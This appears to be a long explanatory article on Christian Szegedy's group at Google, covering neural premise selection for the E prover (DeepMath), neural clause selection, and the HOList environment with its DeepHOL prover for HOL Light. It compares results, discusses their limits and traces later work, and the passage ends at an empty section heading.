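# Christian Szegedy's neural theorem proving program at Google: DeepMath and HOList

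## Formal proof and what the Google group set out to do

Between 2016 and 2020, a group at Google Research trained neural networks to help computers find formal proofs, which are mathematical proofs written in such detail that a computer can check every step. Christian Szegedy, known until then mainly for neural networks that recognize objects in images, co-wrote all of the group's main papers. The group first used networks to assist E, an existing program that searches for proofs. It later built its own prover, which works inside HOL Light, a program people use to write formal proofs. The field was then very small. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts about two papers on the subject in 2016 and about 45 in 2023.

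### Proof assistants and automated provers

A formal proof spells out every step, including the routine ones that a textbook proof leaves to the reader. Harrison (2008), who wrote HOL Light, describes it as a proof in a precise artificial language that permits only a fixed set of steps. Checking such a proof takes no mathematical judgment, so a program can do it.

People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, such as HOL Light, Mizar, Isabelle, Coq or Lean. The user states a theorem and supplies the steps, and the program checks that they follow from the rules of logic. The program itself may have bugs. According to *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019), HOL Light limits this danger by letting only a core of about 400 lines of code create theorems, using a few basic rules. A bug elsewhere may make a proof attempt fail, but it cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

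An automated theorem prover, such as E or Vampire, searches for a proof without human help. The user gives it a statement and a list of premises (theorems, definitions or axioms that the proof may use). Most such provers add the negation of the statement to the premises and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. In 1996 one such prover, William McCune's EQP, settled the Robbins conjecture, then an open problem in algebra.

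The two kinds of program also tend to use different languages. E uses first-order logic, where "for every x" ranges over objects such as numbers. HOL Light uses higher-order logic, which also allows statements about all functions or all properties. Higher-order logic can therefore express the principle of induction in one statement: for every property P, if 0 has P, and n + 1 has P whenever n does, then every natural number has P. A first-order theory of numbers needs a separate axiom for each property.

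### A small proof in HOL Light

Users of HOL Light mostly work backward. They begin with the theorem as a goal, a statement still to be proved, and apply a tactic to it. A tactic is a command that either proves the goal or replaces it with subgoals that together imply it. Many tactics need premises.

Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, give the example of proving that x + 0 = x for every natural number x. It takes three tactic applications:

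1. The user applies the tactic MATCH_MP_TAC with the induction principle, NAT_INDUCTION, as its premise. The tactic matches the end of the principle ("every natural number has P") against the goal, so that P becomes the property "x + 0 = x". What the principle requires is now left to prove: the base case, 0 + 0 = 0, and the induction step, that if n + 0 = n then (n + 1) + 0 = n + 1.
2. The user applies ARITH_TAC, which does simple arithmetic and needs no premise, to the base case. It returns an empty list of subgoals, so the base case is closed.
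3. The same tactic closes the induction step, and with it the original goal.

The example simplifies HOL Light slightly. In the program's help file, Debian's *INDUCT_TAC.doc* (2023), the induction premise is named num_INDUCTION, and a dedicated tactic, INDUCT_TAC, splits the goal more conveniently. The help file uses the same pattern to prove a less trivial result, the formula for the sum of the first n integers. Induction again leaves two subgoals, and one further command closes each.

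A finished proof is therefore a tree whose nodes are goals. Tactics connect each goal to its subgoals, and every branch ends in a tactic that leaves nothing to prove. To find a proof, a program has to choose a tactic and its premises at every node. Choosing the tactic is easier, since there are only a few dozen. But Bansal and colleagues put the number of available premises at around 10,000 per step on average, so a tactic that takes two premises has about 50 million possible pairs.

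Most of these choices are useless. *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space* (Lee, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the rewriting tactic, which uses an equation to replace one expression with another. The tactic can use the premise x² = x · x to turn 3² = z into 3 · 3 = z, but it fails with x + y = y + x because 3² = z contains no plus sign.

### Large libraries and hammers

Automated provers have the same trouble with premises. E's method is complete, meaning that an unlimited search will find a proof of any statement that follows from the premises. But premises can combine with one another, and the results can combine again, so in practice the search is overwhelmed by consequences unrelated to the theorem.

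*Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2010 experiment that shows how bad this gets. The experimenters took 1,000 theorems from the library of the proof assistant Mizar and gave E everything that came before each one, an average of 40,898 formulas. With 30 seconds per theorem, E proved 21, or about 2%. In another test that year with the same time limit, E received only the premises that the human proofs had used, plus some background facts, and proved 31.5% of the whole library. The machines differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size.

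So a person or a program has to pick the premises first. Programs called hammers do this for users of proof assistants. A hammer selects a few dozen to a few hundred promising premises from the library, a step called premise selection. It then translates them and the goal into the language of an automated prover and, if the prover succeeds, rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant. The name comes from Sledgehammer, the hammer for Isabelle.

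Before 2016, the best premise selectors already learned from earlier proofs, though not with deep neural networks. For example, one Mizar theorem states that every relation R equals its intersection with the product of its domain and range, and its proof cites two earlier theorems. A learner records that these two premises went with symbols such as those for relation, domain and range, and ranks them higher when the same symbols appear in a new statement. Another common method, k-nearest neighbors, finds the proved theorems that most resemble the new one and ranks premises by how often those theorems' proofs used them. In both methods, people decided in advance which features of a formula to count, mainly its symbols and subexpressions.

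These simple learners did surprisingly well. In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) automatically proved 39% of 14,185 theorems from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. A year later, in *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013), they proved 40.6% of nearly 58,000 Mizar theorems by running 14 methods in parallel for 30 seconds. The best single method proved 27.3%, compared with 18% for the best earlier result.

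In *DeepMath*, the group's first paper, Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016) wrote that a hammer using existing provers could prove at least 56% of Mizar and Flyspeck with a perfect choice of premises, rather than 40%. On Mizar the difference is about 9,000 theorems. For Mizar, the 56% counts every theorem that a prover had proved with premises chosen by people, by learning programs or by both. It is a lower bound because nobody had tried every possible choice. But some of those runs had time limits of two to five minutes instead of 30 seconds, so better premises may not account for the whole gap.

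The premises of the human proof are also not always the right ones for a machine. Blanchette and colleagues report that provers given exactly the recorded premises re-proved 43% of the Flyspeck theorems, with 15 minutes for each. Kaliszyk and Urban later reached 47% with learned premise selection, although better provers may have contributed.

Counting theorems also overstates the provers' ability, because they tended to prove the theorems with shorter human proofs. When provers could handle 51% of the Mizar theorems, the human proofs of those theorems made up only about 23% of the lines of proof in the library.

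Hammers have since improved but still fail on many theorems. In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023), Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues proved about 60% of the Mizar theorems automatically, and 75% when the provers received only the premises used in the human proofs.

### Two bottlenecks

The Google group studied premise selection as a way to address a larger problem. Alemi and colleagues observed that formal proof could verify mathematics, computer chips and software, but takes too much labor. Flyspeck took about 20 person-years, and the formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a landmark result in algebra, took about twice that. They blamed the lack of autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and proofs. They also blamed weak automated reasoning, which meant that people had to fill in by hand the small steps that human authors skip.

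They argued that progress on either bottleneck would help with the other. Suppose a program translates a textbook sentence into several candidate formal statements. A strong prover can help filter them, because a candidate that it refutes, or that does not fit the next step of the argument, is probably a mistranslation. Successful translation would also turn the mathematical literature into a huge formal library. Provers could draw premises from it, and networks could train on its proofs.

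The second half of this argument seems to me the stronger one.

A prover cannot catch every mistranslation, since a formal statement can be provable and still not mean what the textbook meant. The problem was still open a decade later. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) mention "amazing progress" in 2025 but list whether a formalization matches its original among the field's main challenges.

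The group began with automated reasoning, where tens of thousands of formal proofs were already available as data. Alemi and colleagues defined their task as predicting which premises from a large set were most likely to lead a particular prover, with fixed limits on time and memory, to a proof of a new statement. A good premise is therefore one that helps the prover, whether or not a mathematician would have cited it. Szegedy (2020) later took up the translation problem in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*.

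### How the networks learn

Neural networks compute with numbers, so the group's systems first convert each formula into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training adjusts this conversion so that the embeddings contain information that helps predict useful steps. This means people don't have to choose in advance which symbols or subexpressions matter, which the designers of earlier hammers had to do.

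Imitation learning trains a network to repeat the steps of human proofs. For the proof that x + 0 = x, the network would be given the original goal and trained to output MATCH_MP_TAC and the induction principle. Such examples can come only from proofs that people have already formalized.

A reinforcement learning loop can add to that supply. The prover attempts many theorems, the network trains on the proofs the prover finds, and the improved prover tries again. Kaliszyk and Urban had already done something similar with simpler learners. Over six passes, the number of Mizar theorems with a machine-found proof rose from 27,842 to 32,165. The loop can stall, because a prover that finds no new proofs produces no new training data.

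### The papers and their authors

The main papers appeared over four years:

- June 2016: Alemi and colleagues applied neural networks to premise selection in *DeepMath*. The authors were Alexander Alemi, François Chollet, Niklas Een, Geoffrey Irving, Szegedy and Josef Urban.
- January 2017: Loos, Irving and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, used networks to steer the search inside E. Sarah Loos and Irving wrote it with Szegedy and Cezary Kaliszyk.
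- March 2017: Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017), in *HolStep*, released a training set of about two million proof steps from HOL Light.
- April 2019: Bansal and colleagues released the HOList environment and its prover, DeepHOL. Kshitij Bansal, Loos, Markus Rabe, Szegedy and Stewart Wilcox were the authors.
- May 2019: Paliwal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving*, represented formulas as graphs. Aditya Paliwal was the lead author, with Rabe, Bansal and Szegedy among the others.
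- May 2019: Bansal and colleagues, now including Viktor Toman, trained a prover without human proofs.
- September 2019: Lee and colleagues tested whether a network can predict the results of several rewriting steps from embeddings alone. Dennis Lee wrote the paper with Szegedy, Rabe, Loos and Bansal.
- June 2020: Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, trained a language model to fill in missing parts of formulas. Bansal and Szegedy were the other authors.

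Urban and Kaliszyk, who worked at universities in Prague and Innsbruck, had earlier brought hammers to 40% on Mizar. The Google work grew directly out of hammer research and replaced the simpler learners with deep networks. *DeepMath* lists its authors alphabetically and notes that all contributions count as equal, so its results belong to the group and not to Szegedy alone.

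## DeepMath and neural guidance for automated provers

DeepMath uses neural networks to choose premises from the Mizar library for the theorem prover E. The networks take the text of a formula as input, with no hand-made features. Seven months later, the group put similar networks inside E to guide its proof search.

### How DeepMath ranks premises

The system works in four steps:

1. A network turns the conjecture, the new statement to be proved, into an embedding.
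2. Another network, with the same design but its own weights, does this for each candidate premise.
3. A smaller network takes both embeddings and outputs the probability that the premise will help prove the conjecture.
4. E tries to prove the conjecture from the 16 highest-ranked premises. If it fails, it tries again with 32, and so on up to 1,024. Each attempt lasts about 90 seconds at most.

Computing the embeddings takes the most computation, so DeepMath does it once per formula and stores the result. Only the small network has to run for every pair. The drawback is that the system scores each premise separately, so it does not account for premises that work only in combination or high-ranked premises that are nearly the same.

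The best embedding networks were convolutional. They slide a small window along the formula to detect patterns, then keep the strongest match for each pattern, wherever it occurs. This turns a formula of any length into a list of fixed length, which matters because Mizar formulas range from 5 to 84,299 characters. Adding a recurrent layer, which processes a sequence one element at a time, made the results worse.

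### Symbols represented by their definitions

Alemi and colleagues first trained a network that reads a formula as a string of characters. The network needs no vocabulary, but it can detect only similarities of spelling and structure. Two symbols with related meanings but unrelated names have little in common as character strings.

A network that takes whole words as input sees most of them rarely, because 60.3% of the words in the library occur fewer than 10 times. Such a network normally starts with random numbers for each word and adjusts them whenever the word appears in training, so the numbers for a word with five appearances stay close to random. Many of the words are also opaque. For example, in the first-order version of the Jordan curve theorem, the Mizar phrase "C is Jordan" becomes v1_jordan1(A).

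To solve this, the group represented each symbol by its definition. The character-level network has already computed an embedding for every statement in the library, including the definition of v1_jordan1, and the word-level network uses that definition's embedding to represent the symbol. The word-level network therefore has some information about a symbol's meaning even when the symbol is new to it. Brackets and logical operators, which have no definitions, get fixed random numbers.

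This goes only one level down. Mizar defines the real numbers in terms of the non-negative reals, the non-negative reals in terms of the rationals, and the rationals in terms of the natural numbers. Following every such chain during training would have required too much computation. The group tried repeating the procedure with the improved embeddings but found no measurable gain.

Using definition embeddings instead of ordinary word embeddings raised the share of test theorems proved with up to 1,024 premises from 64.0% to 66.4%. Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban (2019), in *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, credit DeepMath with the first use of the method in theorem proving. Their network ignores symbol names and infers what a symbol does from its place in the problem.

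### Hard negatives

To learn which premises help, a network also needs examples of premises that don't. Random ones are mostly too easy to reject. If the conjecture is about prime numbers, a random statement from the library may well be about topology, and the network learns little from ruling it out.

While the network trained, a separate process kept scoring premises to find hard negatives, which are premises that the known proof did not need but that the network ranked above at least one premise the proof did need. Hard negatives made up about a quarter of the training examples, and the rest were random.

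Training on hard negatives mattered more than the definition embeddings. With hard negatives, E proved twice as many test theorems from the top 16 premises. In a list that short, each useless premise may displace a necessary one. Over all list lengths, the best network's success rate rose from 61.3% to 66.4%.

### Results on Mizar

The experiment used the 32,524 Mizar theorems that some automated prover had already proved. The group held out about 10% of them, used 400 of these to monitor training and tested on the rest. The paper gives the number of test theorems as 2,724 in its text and 2,742 in its table, but the percentages fit only 2,742.

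The baseline was k-nearest neighbors with hand-made features. The table below shows how many theorems the prover E proved with at most the given number of premises.

| Premises | k-nearest neighbors | Best single network | Two networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 674 (24.6%) | 734 (26.8%) | 835 (30.5%) |
| 64 | 1,399 (51.0%) | 1,381 (50.4%) | 1,470 (53.6%) |
| 256 | 1,709 (62.3%) | 1,708 (62.3%) | 1,780 (64.9%) |
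| 1,024 | 1,786 (65.1%) | 1,822 (66.4%) | 1,862 (67.9%) |

The best single network was hardly better than the baseline. It proved 36 more theorems in total, but was behind at 64 premises. Together the two methods proved 74.25% of the test set, so the network proved about 250 theorems that the baseline missed and missed about 214 that the baseline proved. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

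Averaging the scores of the character-level and word-level networks gave a clearer advantage, especially for short lists. Given 16 premises, E proved 24% more theorems with the averaged scores than with the baseline. But this result compares two networks with a single simple learner, and earlier hammers had also improved by combining learners.

The networks make different mistakes from the k-nearest neighbors baseline. All the methods together proved 80.9% of the test theorems, though part of that comes from extra computing time, because each method gives E up to seven more attempts. With the same number of attempts, pairing the best network with the baseline proved more theorems (74.25%) than pairing it with the character-level network (69.8%).

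### Limits of the test

The test set contained only theorems that a machine had already proved, so the 66.4% is not comparable with the 40% that earlier hammers achieved on all of Mizar. The 66.4% corresponds to about 37% of the whole library, with more time per theorem. The selection may also have favored the baseline, since some of the known proofs used premises that k-nearest neighbors had chosen.

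The random split is a further problem. Mizar's theorems have a chronological order, and a random split puts later theorems into the training data. If a later proof uses the same lemma as the test theorem's proof, and for a similar purpose, the network can learn from it that the lemma is useful, even though that later proof did not exist when the test theorem was first proved.

Alemi and colleagues replied that earlier experiments with k-nearest neighbors had given similar results with and without this advantage, as long as each proof used only earlier statements. DeepMath met this condition because E never received a later theorem as a premise. Jakubův and colleagues also report that strict chronological training weakens simple learners only slightly. Neither finding shows that the same is true of deep networks, which can memorize more. But the baseline had the same advantage, so comparing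 it with DeepMath is probably fair.

The best evidence for DeepMath comes from outside the test set. The group ran two of its models on the roughly 25,400 Mizar theorems that had no machine proof, and E proved 823 of them. That is only 3%, but the earlier methods had failed on all of these theorems. Nobody ran the baseline on them with the same time limits, so it is unclear how many of the 823 needed a neural network.

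### Choosing clauses inside E

Premise selection ends when E starts. In their 2017 paper, Loos and colleagues used networks to influence what E does next.

E first turns the premises and the negated conjecture into clauses, which are simple statements joined by "or". For instance, "every prime number is greater than 1" becomes "x is not prime, or x > 1". E keeps a set of processed clauses and a set of unprocessed ones. It repeatedly picks an unprocessed clause, combines it with the processed clauses and adds the consequences to the unprocessed set, until it reaches a contradiction. For example, combining the clause above with "7 is prime" yields "7 > 1".

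Each step can add many new clauses, so whether E finds a proof in time depends largely on the order in which it picks them. Its built-in heuristics take turns using several rankings that are quick to compute, such as oldest first and shortest first.

The group added a clause ranking computed by a neural network. As in DeepMath, two networks compute embeddings and a third combines them. Here the embeddings represent the negated conjecture and a clause, and the third network outputs the probability that the clause will be part of the finished proof. The training data came from 91,877 machine proofs. Clauses used in a proof were the positive examples, and the main negative examples were clauses that E had processed but the proof did not use. To save time, the group left what E has derived so far out of the network's input.

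Speed was the main difficulty. While the network scores one clause on an ordinary processor, E can carry out hundreds or thousands of steps. A search guided by the network often processed only 1% as many clauses as an unguided search. Of the theorems without a machine proof, the guided search proved 383, while E alone proved 458.

The group therefore split the search into two phases. For 20 minutes, E alternated between the network's choices and its own. It then ran for 10 minutes on its fast heuristics alone. The group hoped the slow phase would find the crucial clauses and the fast phase would finish the proof.

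### Comparison with E's own heuristics

On held-out problems with known machine proofs, E proved 96.6% with its best built-in heuristic and 97.3% with the best network. The gain was larger in searches limited to 1,000 processed clauses, where E proved 93.3% with a network and 89.0% without.

The harder test used the 25,361 theorems without a machine proof. Two DeepMath networks, trained in the same way, chose the premises. With the first network's premises, E proved 578 theorems using its own heuristic and 839 when a simple convolutional network guided its search. With the second network's premises, it proved 581 and 935. Guidance raised the number of theorems proved from at least one of the two sets of premises from 674 to 1,101, an increase of 63%.

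The paper's text gives the gain as 86%. That figure is based on E alone proving 2.33% of the theorems, or about 590, but the paper's table lists 674. The 63% figure seems more reliable.

Greater network accuracy did not always help E prove more theorems. A network based on WaveNet, a design for generating audio, correctly predicted whether a proof would use a clause 81.5% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the simple network. But it was slower, and E proved 997 theorems with it, compared with 1,101 with the simple network.

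Across all its experiments, the group proved 1,866 of the 25,361 theorems, or 7.36%. This raised the share of Mizar theorems with a machine proof from 56% to 59%. The total includes proofs from runs without neural guidance. DeepMath's 823 came from the same set of unproved theorems, so the two totals may overlap and cannot simply be added.

Each attempt lasted 30 minutes, twice as long as in the earlier work. Loos and colleagues argued that extra time alone does little for E, because going from 10 to 30 minutes, with more memory, raised its success rate only from 96.1% to 96.5%. But they measured this on theorems with known machine proofs, where there was little room for improvement. The comparison on the harder theorems, where E ran on the same premises with and without guidance, is more convincing.

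### Clause selection since 2017

Later systems needed much less computation for neural guidance. In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) added to the prover Vampire a network that does its slowest computation once, before the search starts, to produce an embedding for each symbol and initial clause. The network then builds the embedding of a new clause from stored embeddings of its parts and of the clauses it came from.

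The network takes about a third of Vampire's computing budget of around 10 seconds per problem. On problems that Vampire could solve either way, it processed 5.5 times fewer clauses on average with the network. Among problems that were not in the training data, it solved 20% more. Vampire no longer needs a second phase or the old heuristics to choose clauses.

*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, September 2026) tested the method on problems from several proof assistants. On 5,000 held-out Mizar problems, each supplied with the premises used in the human proof, the number solved doubled from 1,543 to 3,101. The gain was 93.5% on Coq problems and 24.7% on Isabelle problems.

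These networks do not seem to have learned to prove theorems in general. A network trained on one collection usually made Vampire perform worse than its default on the others. The only exception was a network trained on TPTP, a standard collection of test problems, which helped on Mizar. TPTP contains some Mizar problems, and when the experimenters removed them, the advantage disappeared. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that the networks mostly learn to handle the way each collection's problems are translated into first-order logic.

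New mathematics hinders neural guidance less than a new translation does. To guide E, Jakubův and colleagues trained networks that ignore symbol names, and tested them on 13,370 theorems from newer Mizar articles, over half of which contained new terms. Guided E proved 58% more of these theorems than standard E, about the same advantage as on the older library. Training on several collections at once also helps. After 17 days of training on all four of the 2026 collections, a single network came within 5% of the specialized networks on each.

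The doubling on Mizar also overstates the practical benefit, because it compares the network with a single default strategy. Provers usually run many strategies in sequence, and each can solve problems that others miss. On TPTP, adding neural strategies to such a sequence increased the number of problems solved by 4.1% in the long run. The gain was 12.2% at about 10 seconds, which is closer to how long a user of a hammer will wait.

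### Premise selection for Lean

Much of the recent work on premise selection concerns Lean, whose main library, Mathlib, has hundreds of thousands of theorems and definitions. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) keeps DeepMath's idea of embedding the goal and the premises separately. Its system measures how close the two embeddings are, so it needs no third network to compare them. It can also embed definitions that a user has just written, which DeepMath did not need to do because its experiments used a fixed library.

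On held-out Mathlib theorems, their hammer proved 33.3% with the neural selector and 27.5% with MePo, an older method that compares symbols using hand-written rules. Combining the two again did better, reaching 37.6%. With the premises from the human proofs, the hammer proved 43.0%. Better premise selection could therefore add several percentage points, but most of the remaining failures have other causes. Some goals do not translate well into the external prover's language, and others need induction, which the hammer does not support.

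Rare items are still a problem, as they were for DeepMath. In *DAPS*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the most-used tenth of Mathlib's entries receives 56% of all references. Selectors tend to favor these entries over rare or recent lemmas. Their selector also uses data on which entries each premise depends on. On theorems from source files held out of training, it placed 78.7% of the needed premises in the top 16, about 11 percentage points more than the selector of Zhu and colleagues.

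The purpose of premise selection is also changing. Large language models now write whole Lean proofs and have memorized many common lemmas, so they can often do without a selector. Chen and colleagues argue that the models still need one for lemmas too new or rare to have been memorized. With premises from their selector, the success rate of one such model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, rose from 49.9% to 54.0% on a set of competition problems.

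## HOList and DeepHOL: learning to prove inside a proof assistant

DeepMath and the guided version of E both relied on an existing program to do the proving. The group next wanted its own prover that would apply tactics in HOL Light as a human user does, and it began with a dataset.

### HolStep

HOL Light derives many statements during a proof attempt, and the finished proof uses only some of them. HolStep, a dataset that Kaliszyk and colleagues released in 2017, labels such statements from 11,400 proofs as used or unused, and a network has to predict the label. The two labels are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

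A simple model based only on which symbols occur in a statement reached 71%, and the best networks reached 83%. Giving the networks the theorem being proved as an additional input did not raise their scores. This is suspicious, because a statement's usefulness should depend on the theorem being proved. Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that their networks matched short patterns of symbols and did no logical reasoning.

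In *HOList*, Bansal and colleagues also objected that nobody knew how accuracy on HolStep's fixed data related to the number of theorems a prover could prove. A proof needs several good choices in a row, and a network that is right about most statements can still miss one the proof needs. The team therefore built an environment where HOL Light carries out the network's choices and the score is the share of theorems proved.

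### HOL Light as an environment

HOList is a modified version of HOL Light that other programs can control through two commands. One command submits a goal, a tactic and the tactic's premises, and HOL Light returns either an error or a list of subgoals. The other registers a theorem, so that later commands can cite it by number instead of repeating it.

HOL Light normally requires users to work on subgoals in a fixed order. In HOList, each request includes the goal it applies to, so a search program can work on goals in any order and on many machines at once. Loading all the libraries can take 20 minutes, but HOList starts in seconds because it loads only a small part of them and registers the remaining theorems.

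The added code could contain bugs, so HOList includes a proof checker. It translates a finished proof into ordinary HOL Light code and runs that code, so that HOL Light's small trusted core checks every step.

The benchmark contains 29,462 theorems in three collections. The "core" collection has 2,320 basic theorems, "complex" has 16,623 from complex analysis and related fields such as topology and measure theory, and "flyspeck" has 10,519 from the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The group used 60% of the theorems for training, 20% for validation and 20% for final tests. To prove a theorem, a prover may use only premises that come before it in the library. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the 3,225 validation theorems of the complex collection.

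HOList supplies formulas as S-expressions, a notation that uses nested brackets to show a formula's structure. If f is a function from real numbers to real numbers and x is a real number, f(x) becomes:

`(a (v (fun (real) real) f) (v real x))`

The letter *a* stands for applying a function to an argument, and *v* introduces a variable and is followed by the variable's type and name. So the first inner bracket describes f, whose type is "function from reals to reals", and the last describes x.

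This notation is fully explicit but long, with around 500 tokens (brackets, names and other symbols) in the average goal. HOL Light also generates thousands of names, such as ?345882, for types and variables. Most appear too rarely for a network to learn anything about them, and a name that two statements share could reveal that they are related. The group replaced these names with a small standard set, which left 1,254 distinct tokens.

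### How DeepHOL chooses a step

DeepHOL, the prover that came with HOList, has to choose a tactic and its premises for each goal. One network turns the goal g into an embedding G(g), and a small classifier uses this embedding to score 41 tactics. Another network turns each available premise p into an embedding P(p). A third network, the combiner, then computes a score for the premise:

score(p) = C(G(g), P(p), t)

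Here t is the tactic. A simpler version of DeepHOL leaves t out, so every tactic gets the same ranking of premises. DeepHOL supplies each promising tactic with the highest-scoring premises.

The design resembles DeepMath's, and DeepHOL also computes the premise embeddings in advance. But DeepMath ranked premises once per theorem, while DeepHOL ranks them again for every subgoal. A premise that is useless for the original theorem may be needed for a later subgoal.

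DeepHOL searches breadth-first, trying tactics on the original goal, then on all the resulting subgoals, then on their subgoals. For each goal, it tries tactics in order of rank until enough have succeeded or too many have failed. A tactic counts as successful if HOL Light accepts it, even if the new subgoals are harder than the old goal. DeepHOL therefore keeps several alternatives open and stops when one of them has no unproved subgoals left.

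If two tactics lead to the same subgoal, DeepHOL stores it only once. Without this rule, the search could keep using an equation to rewrite x² as x · x and back.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The group first trained DeepHOL to imitate the human proofs, then ran a reinforcement learning loop. In each round, DeepHOL attempted 2,000 random training theorems on 1,000 processor cores, with at most five minutes and 100 goals per theorem. The network trained on the proofs from these attempts along with the human ones. New proofs made up a fixed share of the training examples, so they had an effect right away even when there were few.

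The machine proofs needed cleaning before training because DeepHOL gives a tactic a premise list of fixed length. A tactic that needs two premises may receive 20, and a network trained on the whole list would learn to treat the 18 unneeded premises as correct choices.

DeepHOL therefore prunes the premises of each successful step one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. It removes a premise, runs the tactic again, and restores the premise only if the result changes. The premises that remain become positive examples, and the removed ones become hard negatives.

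| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Built-in first-order tactic, no premises | 6.1% |
| Same tactic, premises chosen by a network | 9.2% |
| Imitation, basic network | 31.72% |
| Imitation, deeper network | 32.65% |
| Loop, same premise ranking for all tactics | 36.3% |
| Loop, separate premise ranking for each tactic | 38.9% |

Even with premises chosen by a network, HOL Light's built-in first-order tactic alone proved only 9.2% of the theorems, so most of DeepHOL's success came from choosing among tactics and combining them. The loops used the basic network, so 31.72% is the fairer baseline for them.

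DeepHOL also proved 752 of 2,000 Flyspeck theorems, or about 38%, although its training loop used only the other two collections. In 2012, Kaliszyk and Urban's hammer had proved 39% of a different selection of Flyspeck theorems. DeepHOL was roughly as good as older methods, but not clearly better.

### Why ranking accuracy said little

Running the prover on all validation theorems is slow, so during training the group used quicker measures. One was how often the network ranked a premise from the human proof above a random premise. The network got this wrong only about 1% of the time, yet the best imitation model proved less than a third of the theorems.

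The number of premises explains much of this. If a random premise outranks the needed one 1% of the time, 100 of 10,000 premises will rank above it on average. DeepHOL gives a tactic at most 32 premises, so the needed one may well be missing.

The measure also barely separates good networks from bad ones. *BAIT* (Lamont, Norrish and colleagues, 2024) compared several network designs on the HOList data. A model that ignores the order of symbols ranked the true premise higher 98.0% of the time, and the best design did so 98.7% of the time. The models differed more at predicting the human's tactic, with accuracies from 32.1% to 39.5%. That measure is also flawed, because it counts a tactic that would have worked as wrong if the human chose another.

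### Learning without human proofs

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal and colleagues removed the human proofs from the training data. The network started with random weights and could learn only from proofs that the prover found. The original loop soon stalled, and the prover ended up proving only 7.0% of the validation theorems.

Useful premises were hard to find by chance among thousands, so the group took some from the network's ranking and others from tf-idf, a standard method for searching documents. Here the goal is the query and the library's theorems are the documents, and the method looks for theorems that share tokens with the goal.

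The method gives rare tokens more weight. If n of the library's N theorems contain a token, its weight is log(N/n). In a library of 10,000 theorems, a token that occurs in 10 of them has a weight of about 6.9, one that occurs in half has a weight of 0.7, and one that occurs in all of them has a weight of zero. A goal about orthogonal matrices therefore retrieves other theorems about orthogonal matrices, and brackets have no effect. The method also ignores a random 10% of the goal's tokens each time, so that repeated attempts at the same goal try different premises.

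On a sample of human proofs, the top 16 suggestions contained only 15% of the premises people had used. But even an occasional success gives the prover something new to learn from.

| Training | Final network | All checkpoints together |
|---|---|---|
| Loop without human proofs | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Same, with tf-idf premises | 56.3% | 64.2% |
| Loop with human proofs and tf-idf premises | 59.9% | 69.1% |

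The last column counts every theorem that any version of the network proved in the regular checks during training. With human proofs, the tf-idf premises hardly mattered, since the loop reached 59.5% without them.

Two further experiments suggest that the network learned to do more than copy the tf-idf ranking. When tf-idf chose all the premises and the network chose only the tactics, all checkpoints together proved 43%, compared with 64.2% for the combination. In the other experiment, the group used tf-idf and random tactics to prove about 20% of the training theorems, then started the original loop from those proofs. The loop no longer stalled, but its final result was lower than that of the loop that used tf-idf throughout, so the tf-idf suggestions were useful even after the start.

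### Why extra premises do little harm

This approach works only if a tactic can tolerate useless premises. To test this, Bansal and colleagues took steps from human proofs, added random premises and reran each step with a one-second time limit. They did this for the rewriting tactic, which applies equations, and for MESON, which searches for a first-order proof.

| Extra premises | MESON still succeeds | Rewriting gives the same result |
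|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 93.0% |
| 16 | 53.0% | 85.8% |
| 32 | 6.0% | 73.1% |

Rewriting is robust to extra premises because most equations don't match anything in the goal and so have no effect. MESON has to consider every premise in its search, and with 32 extra ones it usually runs out of time. A few wrong guesses therefore do little harm, and pruning later removes them from the training data. The test may be slightly too favorable because it used random premises, while those chosen by tf-idf share tokens with the goal and are more likely to interfere.

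The experiments needed so much computing that the group could run only a few variants. One loop ran for five days on 2,000 processors and eight graphics chips, which adds up to more than 25 years of processor time.

### The remaining human contribution

The prover learned without human proofs, but it still relied on people to write the theorems, put them in order and program the tactics. The order helps considerably. Library authors usually prove the lemmas a difficult theorem needs before the theorem itself, so many of the intermediate steps are already available to the prover. Bansal and colleagues deliberately left aside the problem of inventing statements worth proving.

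DeepHOL also could not use tactics that require a new term, or mathematical expression, because it could pick existing theorems from a list but could not write expressions itself. For example, proving that a number with some property exists usually requires naming such a number.

The 2019 networks also ignored local hypotheses, which are the assumptions that hold at one point in a proof. In the induction step of a proof that x + 0 = x, the prover may assume that n + 0 = n and has to show that (n + 1) + 0 = n + 1. Once a tactic has moved the assumption to the list of hypotheses, the network receives only the equation to be proved. HOL Light still has the assumption, and some tactics use it, but the network has to choose a tactic without it. Paliwal and colleagues called this a serious limitation.

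Bansal and colleagues wrote that their prover outperformed one trained only on human proofs. They compared its 56.3% with the 49.95% that Paliwal and colleagues had achieved by imitation with a graph neural network. Both provers used the same network design, but the imitation prover tried the five best tactics for each goal, while the newer one considered up to 20, so some of the gain may come from the wider search. The comparison between 56.3% and 59.9% is more reliable, because those two loops differed only in whether they used human proofs.

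### How others used HOList

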